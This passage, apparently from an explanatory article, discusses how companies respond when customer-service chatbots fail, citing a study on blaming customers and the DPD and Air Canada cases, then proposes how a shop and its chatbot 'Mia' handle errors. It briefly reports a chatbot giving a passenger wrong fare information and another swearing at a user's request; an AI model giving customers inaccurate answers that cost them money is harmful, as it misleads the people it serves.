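Blaming customers kindly therefore did less damage than blaming them coldly, particularly when news reports had blamed someone else. The study doesn't show that blaming customers is a good idea, because it never tested a response in which the airline accepted responsibility. It also didn't compare the chatbot's failure with a human employee's mistake or a website fault. The accusation may also be false. DPD's customer did ask its bot to swear, but Air Canada's passenger had asked an ordinary question about fares.

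For a small mistake, Mia can withdraw the wrong answer and give the right one without claiming to feel anything. When a reply has cost a customer money, insulted them or put them in danger, the shop should speak to them itself, because it chose to use the chatbot and can change or remove it. The developer may have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The person who speaks for the shop also needs the power to put things right. An Air Canada employee admitted the error to a passenger, but the passenger had to go to a tribunal for the money.
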